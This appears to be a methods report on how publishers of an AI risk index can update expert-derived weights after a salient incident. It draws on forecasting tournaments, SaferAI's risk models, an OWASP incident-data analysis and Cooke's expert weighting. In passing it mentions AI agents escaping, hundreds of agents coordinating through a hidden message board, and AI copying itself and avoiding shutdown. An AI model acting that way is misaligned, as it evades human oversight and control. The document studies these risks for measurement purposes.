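Hemming and colleagues don't report testing the protocol in the aftermath of a shock. The tournament must have included questions that people answered soon after dramatic news, but the guide doesn't separate them from the rest. The protocol makes factual estimates more accurate in general, so it is reasonable to expect some of that benefit to remain after an incident, though how much is unknown.

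### Asking before anything happens

Organisers can keep fresh headlines from distorting answers by asking experts in advance what they would conclude if a certain event occurred. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, the non-profit that models AI risks as chains of steps, did this with benchmark results. For each factor in a model, such as the chance that an attacker completes one stage of a cyberattack, experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They estimate the factor assuming that a given task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve.

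Suppose an expert's probabilities for one stage are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 55% across the five tasks. When a new AI system solves the fourth task but not the fifth, the risk model uses 40%. The expert gave that answer before anyone knew the result, so publicity about the new system can't have influenced it.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine followed the IDEA protocol for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. That model has ten factors with five tasks each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate has four parts, so every expert had to give 200 numbers, plus written reasons, in each of two rounds. According to SaferAI's methodology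 paper, a single model can take up to a month of part-time work.

Even careful experts make mistakes in a task this long. One apparently overlooked the baseline for attackers without AI and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. In a panel of nine, one such answer can noticeably change the average.

For the other eight models, SaferAI had an AI model play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Automated answers might help draft a questionnaire, but they can't yet replace a panel where the size of the harm matters. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

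SaferAI's stored answers describe indicator values and harm, not weights, and they depend on benchmark results rather than incidents. Murray and colleagues considered using incident reports as an input but judged them too scarce and not necessarily informative about new AI systems. A publisher could still adapt the method by asking for a conditional weight for each event on its list of triggers. One question might be, "If an outside investigator confirms that AI agents have attacked another company, what weight would you give loss of control?" Five such questions would be manageable, but asking five for each of 24 risks would require 120 answers.

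There is no stored answer for an incident that nobody foresaw, and experts may learn the most from such incidents. Even a foreseen incident comes with details that the question left out. An expert who had considered "an escape" may not have imagined 700 agents coordinating through a hidden message board. Stored answers also go out of date as defences change. They therefore work better as a comparison for the panel's new answers than as a replacement for them.

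### Which events would change an expert's mind?

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk in April and May 2023. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.1%.

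Over eight weeks, participants looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their beliefs the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the typical worried participant and the typical sceptic by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So an index publisher shouldn't expect one incident to make a divided panel agree.

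The two groups also found different questions informative. The most informative questions for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. For the worried group, they were about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An incident might therefore change many answers in one group and few in the other. A panel average would hide this difference, so publishers should keep each expert's conditional answers.

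Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among people they trust would suggest surprising new information. Learning from peers this way is sensible for an individual but causes problems for a survey. If ten experts revise their answers after hearing that a respected colleague has, the panel appears to have ten new judgments when it has one. This is a good reason to collect private answers quickly after an incident.

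By the end of the project, the worried group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen slightly, to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Publicity can therefore be evidence about the risk, because a widely watched danger may be less likely to escalate. A panel might reasonably lower an estimate after a frightening incident, so panellists should give their reasons on the form as well as their numbers.

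### Comparing stated updates with actual ones

If experts say in advance how an event would change their estimates, organisers can later check whether it did. The project's report includes an illustrative sceptic who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that some warning event will occur. The sceptic would move to 3.37% if it occurs and to 0.41% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, because their average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, equals the current estimate:

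$$0.20\times3.37\%+0.80\times0.41\%\approx1\%$$

An expert who instead planned to move to 10% after the event and stay at 1% without it would fail this test, since the average is 2.8%. Either the current estimate is too low or the planned reaction is too strong. Organisers can find such contradictions before an incident and let the expert fix them.

Suppose the event then occurs. The sceptic had planned to move from 1% to 3.37%, treating the event as evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 3.5. If the sceptic now says 10%, the odds have risen elevenfold, far more than planned. Comparing odds also works if the estimate had changed before the event. From 2%, the planned update would lead to about 6.6%.

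The check applies equally if the deadline passes without the event. That is good news, so the sceptic should drop from 1% to 0.41%.

A gap between the planned and actual change doesn't prove that publicity distorted the answer. The event may have been worse than the question described, or something else may have happened in the same month. Organisers should hide the stored answer until the expert has given a new one, because people may otherwise repeat their old figure to look consistent. They should then ask the expert to explain the gap. Most of the project's questions won't have answers until 2030, so its participants' planned and actual updates can't be fully compared before then.

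The check is simpler for weights. If an expert said that an escape would justify a weight of 0.35 on loss of control and now gives 0.45, the organisers can ask what accounts for the extra 0.10.

### When assessors disagree

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes another way to handle disagreement. It adapts techniques from nuclear power and aerospace for teams that assess a particular AI system. Assessors place each risk in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The likelihood bands run from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds longer than one in a trillion.

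The assessors first estimate independently. If their answers differ widely, they compare their assumptions and may revise their estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues call this recalibration, although it compares assessors with one another rather than with data. The assessors don't have to agree. The team uses the highest remaining estimate as the final result to avoid understating the risk.

Assessors record their assumptions and how much each estimate depends on them. This record would be useful after an incident because they could check which assumptions the incident contradicted. If a low estimate depended on the assumption that isolated agents can't communicate, the July breach of Hugging Face would be a clear reason to revisit that estimate.

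Keeping the highest estimate is less suitable for an index. If each of five assessors has a 10% chance of overestimating a risk by one band, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. A larger team would get higher results simply because of its size, and after an incident the most alarmed member could decide the outcome. The rule may suit a safety check in which missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. But taking the highest weight for every risk would usually give a total above 1, and scaling the weights back down would remove the intended caution. The method's software is also still in initial user testing, so there is little evidence yet of how the comparison works in practice.

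### A protocol for re-asking after an incident

These methods can be combined into a procedure for an index of AI risk. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some parts have more support than others.

| Step | What the organisers do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before any incident | Store each expert's conditional answers for the listed trigger events | SaferAI did this for benchmark results; using it for incidents is an inference |
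| 2. First two weeks | Ask the same experts for private answers, without showing them their old ones | Private first answers are part of the tested IDEA protocol; hiding old answers is an inference |
| 3. Same form | Ask separately about how often incidents happen and how much harm each one does | Inference, from the arithmetic of double counting |
| 4. Same form | Add comparison questions about risks that the incident doesn't concern | Inference, from the checks in Ly's study of physicians |
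| 5. Weeks three and four | Send everyone the same evidence brief and hold a discussion | Discussion tested for factual questions; the content of the brief is an inference |
| 6. After the discussion | Collect second private answers, with reasons | Tested for factual questions, but not after a shock |
| 7. Six months later | Repeat the questions | Inference, from reactions that faded in other fields |

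The brief should state what investigators have confirmed about the incident and what remains unknown. It should also give base rates, meaning how many similar incidents have occurred, over how many years and among how many systems. It should include periods with few or no incidents, and any evidence on whether safeguards or luck limited the damage.

Hemming and colleagues advise giving experts background information only after the first round, because they may anchor on any number they see. SaferAI gave its experts base rates and incident reports while they were making their estimates. The case for waiting is weaker after a famous incident, because experts have already seen plenty of numbers in the news. Sending the brief after the first round still lets the publisher see how much it changed the answers. A publisher with a large panel could instead give the brief to a random half before the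 first round and compare the two halves' first answers.

Organisers can also check whether experts read the brief critically by planting errors in it. SaferAI altered three of twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. Only one reviewer was tested, but the check takes little effort and is worth doing if the organisers correct the errors before the discussion.

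As a made-up example, take the three-indicator index, with a weight of 0.30 on loss of control. Assume that each indicator value measures how often incidents happen and that each weight is proportional to the harm per incident. An agent then escapes, and the panel gives these average answers:

| When | Escapes expected per year | Harm per escape | Change in harm per incident for the other two indicators | Weight on loss of control |
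|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the escape | 0.20 | $50 million | | 0.30 |
| First private answers | 0.50 | $100 million | +10% | 0.44 |
| After the brief and discussion | 0.33 | $65 million | +10% | 0.34 |
| Six months later | 0.30 | $60 million | +5% | 0.33 |

To get the last weight, the organisers multiply 0.30 by 60/50, which gives 0.36, and multiply the other two weights' total of 0.70 by 1.05, which gives 0.735. They then divide 0.36 by the new total of 1.095, so loss of control has a weight of 0.33. Experts learned nothing about the other two indicators from the escape, so the rise in those answers probably reflects a gloomier mood. Most of the mood's effect cancels out when the panel is asked about all three indicators, because weights depend only on relative harm.

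If the organisers had asked a single question about expected harm per year, the answers after the discussion would have implied a weight of about 0.46 instead of 0.34, and the index would have counted the higher rate of escapes twice.

Six months may be too soon to ask the panel again, because the managers in the hurricane study were reacting most strongly at about that point. The publisher should ask again at later scheduled reviews and label the new weight as provisional until then. If it needs a figure sooner, it can use the one the panel gave after the discussion, provided the change is larger than the panel's usual random variation.

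## Can weights be recalibrated from data without a new panel?

A publisher can *recalibrate* existing weights without a new survey by adjusting them to fit observed data or the experts' measured accuracy. Asking a panel again takes weeks, and the new answers may still reflect some of the alarm that followed the incident. One AI project has combined incident records with an expert vote, but it produced a ranking rather than index weights. The evidence on scoring experts on their accuracy comes from volcanology, engineering and other fields.

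### The OWASP list and 6,639 incidents

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks in software built on large language models. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. For the edition published in early August, OWASP (2026) also drew on thousands of recorded incidents. Two leaders of the project, Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson, describe the calculation in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Their paper isn't the official OWASP document and hasn't been peer reviewed.

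About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance. To compare these scores with incident data, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 incidents from three databases of software flaws and one of AI harms, and could label 6,639 of them. Three language models assigned each incident to one of the 20 risks or to none.

The models made many mistakes. When they labelled an incident as prompt injection, in which an input makes a model act against its developer's intentions, they were right 93% of the time. For flaws in the searchable stores of text that some models draw on, they were right only 13% of the time. Raw counts would therefore mislead, and the analysis corrects them. In its simplest form, such a correction is

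$$\text{true cases}\approx\text{labelled cases}\times\frac{\text{share of labels that are right}}{\text{share of true cases found}}$$

If the models put 100 incidents under one risk, 80 of them belong there, and the models find only half of all true cases, the estimated number of true cases is 100 × 0.8/0.5 = 160. The paper uses a fuller statistical model, which includes the uncertainty about both shares in the final ranking.

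Some of those shares are assumptions. Nobody checked the labels on incidents from the harm database. For 16 of the 20 risks, the analysis assumes that the models found only about 1% of the true cases there. That assumption alone would multiply a count by about 100. The answer key is uncertain too, because a single reviewer judged all 1,200 of its incidents and overrode the models' consensus on 553.

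After the correction, the incident ranking agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.20 for the 17 risks that could be compared. Its 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no more than chance would. These five risks had the largest mismatches:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank | Suggested reason for the gap |
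|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | Strong defences keep successful attacks rare |
| Planting false data in a model's lasting memory | 4 | 16 | Too new to have much of a record |
| Attacks through the tools a model uses | 7 | 16 | Too new to have much of a record |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | Many deepfake cases, and overlapping definitions |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 | A very broad definition |

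Lambros and Wilson still call the expert ranking robust, because none of the four language models they tested did better than the original classifier. That test shows that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on which of these classifiers produced it, but it can't show that the experts were right.

### What the 0.75 and 0.25 mean

The final ranking combines the two sources after putting them on a common scale, with 0.75 on the expert vote and 0.25 on the incident data. These numbers weigh two sources of evidence, not two risks. The same split applies to seven of the ten risks on the list, while the positions of the other three depend on the vote alone. An index could blend its weights in the same way:

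$$\text{new weight}=0.75\times\text{expert estimate}+0.25\times\text{incident estimate}$$

In the three-indicator index, the experts' weights are 0.5 for misuse, 0.3 for loss of control and 0.2 for systemic harm. If the three risks' shares of all recorded harm are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the blended weights are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The publisher should use harm per incident instead of total harm if the indicator values already record frequency.

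Lambros and Wilson give several reasons for limiting the incident data to a quarter of the total weight. The list exists to express practitioners' consensus, so the vote should count most. The incident data are noisy, come only from public databases, miss some kinds of incident more than others, and agree only weakly with the vote. The last reason is poor, because a disagreement between two sources doesn't show which one is wrong. Lambros and Wilson argue that a quarter is enough for the data to move a risk noticeably when the gap between the data and the vote is large, but not enough to overturn the consensus.

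Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information kept the top two places in the published list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency (giving a model too many powers or permissions) rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, in which attackers run up huge computing costs, rose from tenth to sixth, and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports the largest fall, from fifth to tenth, for applications that pass on a model's output without checking it.

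These moves can't all be attributed to the incidents. Unbounded consumption was one of the three risks ranked by the vote alone, so its own incident count can't explain its rise. The definitions of several risks also changed between editions. A cleaner test would compare the 2026 list with one based only on the 2026 vote.

One event also barely changes a count this large. The July breach of Hugging Face would add at most a few records to thousands, however much the press wrote about it. This protects the ranking from headlines, but an incident that taught experts something new would have just as little effect on the count.

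### A fixed split or a split by precision

The usual statistical alternative to a fixed split is precision weighting, in which each estimate counts in proportion to one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the experts put the weight on loss of control at 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the incident data put it at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then

$$\frac{0.30/0.05^2+0.50/0.10^2}{1/0.05^2+1/0.10^2}=\frac{120+50}{400+100}=0.34$$

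The experts get 80% of the say and the incidents 20%. A fixed 0.75/0.25 split gives 0.35, so the choice of method makes almost no difference here. The results diverge when the incident data get better or worse:

| Standard deviation of the incident estimate | Incidents' share of the say | Weight by precision | Weight by fixed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
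| 0.05 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.025 | 80% | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Halving a standard deviation takes about four times as many independent incidents. A publisher that keeps the fixed split for years would therefore ignore most of the information a growing database could provide, unless it promises to review the split on set dates.

However, the standard deviation covers only random error. If some kinds of harm are rarely recorded in public databases, collecting more records reduces the estimate's random error but not its bias. In the table's last row, the two estimates are 0.20 apart, which is 3.6 times the standard deviation of their difference. A gap that large suggests that at least one estimate is biased or that they measure different things, and the publisher should find out which before averaging them.

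One remedy is to add an allowance for bias. Suppose the publisher thinks that uneven reporting adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.08, however many incidents the database contains. Even a perfect count of the reported incidents would then get only 28% of the say:

$$\frac{1/0.08^2}{1/0.05^2+1/0.08^2}\approx0.28$$

That is close to OWASP's quarter. A fixed split can therefore be reasonable when bias matters more than random error, although Lambros and Wilson didn't derive theirs this way.

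There is also a practical case for fixed splits. Winkler and Clemen (1992) report in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* that weighting forecasts by estimated accuracy tends to do badly in practice, partly because the estimated weights are unstable. A publisher rarely knows either standard deviation well. If the experts are overconfident, their stated standard deviation will be too small, and precision weighting will give them too much influence.

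Both methods also treat the expert vote and the incident database as independent, but experts who vote after a famous incident have read about the same event that the database has just recorded. The event can then raise both estimates, in which case the blend counts it twice. A vote from before the incident avoids this problem, which is an advantage of recalibrating old weights instead of collecting new ones.

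### Why frequent incidents say little about rare catastrophes

Even a complete and accurate count of incidents would leave out most of the expected harm from some risks. Suppose a database contains 1,000 misinformation incidents that did $10,000 of damage each, and ten escapes by AI agents that did no damage. Weighting by recorded harm would give the escapes zero weight. But if each escape had one chance in 1,000 of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm from the ten escapes was $100 million, ten times the harm from all the misinformation.

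Ten escapes are too few to tell whether the chance of disaster per escape is one in 1,000. Even if the chance were as high as 26%, ten escapes in a row would pass without a disaster about one time in 20. A record of 1,000 harmless escapes would suggest only that the chance is below about 0.3%, three times the figure assumed here. The estimate for the worst outcomes therefore has to come mainly from experts or from models of how a disaster would unfold. An index could still use incidents to recalibrate the part of a weight that reflects everyday harm and keep the catastrophic part separate.

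### Weighting the experts instead

Data can also show which experts to trust. In Roger Cooke's classical model, each expert answers test questions, usually called seed or calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will learn later. For each question, the expert gives three values that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest.

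Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. With $N$ questions, expected shares $p_k$ and actual shares $s_k$ in the four ranges,

$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The accuracy score is the probability, according to a standard statistical test, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by chance. Here are two made-up experts who each answered ten questions:

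| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | T | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

A second score rewards informative answers, meaning narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving very wide ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If A and B are equally informative, A gets more than 99% of the weight. The full method also drops every expert whose accuracy score is below a cut-off chosen to maximize the combined panel's score.

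Weighting experts by their performance can also change the weights on risks. Suppose expert A's average estimate of the harm from one escape was $40 million and expert B's was $100 million. Counting them equally gives $70 million, while performance weighting gives about $40 million if A receives nearly all the weight. A publisher who learns the answers to the test questions after the survey can reweight the experts using their stored estimates. Like the IDEA protocol, this method doesn't suit judgments of pure importance, because skill at estimating facts doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of what matters.

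### Forecasting a volcano for 17 years

The longest published series of elicitations with this method comes from volcanology. The Soufrière Hills volcano, on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, began erupting in July 1995 and killed 19 people in June 1997. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes the risk assessments that began that December. A scientific committee usually met every six months and estimated the probability of major hazards, such as explosions, over the next year.

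The committee regarded each assessment as valid only until the next "significant event", a loosely defined trigger for updating it. It kept the same basic method from 1997 onwards so that officials could compare one assessment with the next.

The committee could check its forecasts because the outcomes of most were known within a year. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) reports scores for 110 forecasts, 75 of them about dangers to life. Each score compares a forecast's squared error with that of a simple baseline derived from how often such events occur. The committee beat the baseline in 84 of the 110 forecasts, including 61 of the 75 about dangers to life.

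This is good evidence that structured expert forecasts can be useful in a long crisis. But beating a simple baseline doesn't show that performance weights are better than equal ones. The scores also combine forecasts made soon after an eruption with those made in quiet periods, so they can't show whether the method limits overreaction.

Aspinall also presents a way to update a forecast between meetings, using a network of probabilities that links conditions beneath the volcano to what instruments would detect. Before anyone enters observations, the network gives a 22.8% chance that the eruption will restart. Observations of swelling deep underground and high gas output raise this to 42.1%, and adding a certain type of earthquake raises it to 63.0%. The links are fixed before the observations arrive, so people's alarm on the day can't change them. An AI index could link escapes, test results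 and safeguards in a similar way, but scientists know far more about how volcanoes behave than anyone does about how AI agents fail.

### Do good scores carry over to new questions?

Weighting experts by performance helps only if those who did well on the test questions also do well on the real ones. The classical model scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same questions to set and judge the weights, and measured success with the model's own formula.

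Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the questions into halves, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. If the two weightings were equally good, a result at least that strong would happen about once in 210 times.

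Cooke argues that removing single questions is unfair to performance weights because it favours whichever expert did worse on the missing question. Colson and Cooke (2017) illustrate this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* with two experts who put the chance of heads at 0.8 and 0.2. If a coin has landed heads and tails equally often, the experts deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail falls from 0.5 to 0.32.

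In their own test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this result to 42 of 49 studies. But performance weights had a lower average accuracy score on the held-out questions, 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Their combined score was higher because their ranges were narrower.

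The answer depends partly on whether the publisher values accuracy or narrow ranges more. Someone choosing between two reactor designs may accept slightly less accuracy to get much narrower ranges. That trade is less attractive for an index of AI risk, because the worst outcome may lie at the far end of a wide range. Cooke, who developed the method, also co-wrote both of the larger tests described here.

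### Test questions for AI risk

Good test questions for an AI panel would be close to the panel's subject and have answers that nobody on it knows yet. Organisers could ask what score the best model will reach on a certain benchmark by December, how many escapes a named database will record next quarter, or what an unpublished safety audit found. Some of LEAP's forecasts could also serve as test questions once their deadlines pass. Organisers can immediately score questions about existing but unpublished facts.

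Ten questions, a common number, may be too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments. Far fewer are enough to identify someone as badly overconfident as expert B, but not to reliably rank experts who are nearly equal.

Related questions provide less information than their number suggests. In three studies with similar questions about several regions or periods, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. Benchmark scores probably have the same problem. An unexpectedly strong new AI model may beat everyone's forecasts on five benchmarks at once, and a well-calibrated expert would then seem to have made five separate mistakes. Adding more benchmarks would help little, so organisers should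 mix them with questions on other topics, such as regulation, company spending and incident reports.

A salient incident could distort the experts' scores in the same way. Colson and Cooke found that removing a single question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. If a breach settles several questions, experts who expected trouble that quarter could get most of the weight, even if they expect it every quarter. Publishers can reduce this danger by choosing the questions in advance and counting those that depend on the same event as one. They should also wait until the questions cover some quiet months before changing any weights.
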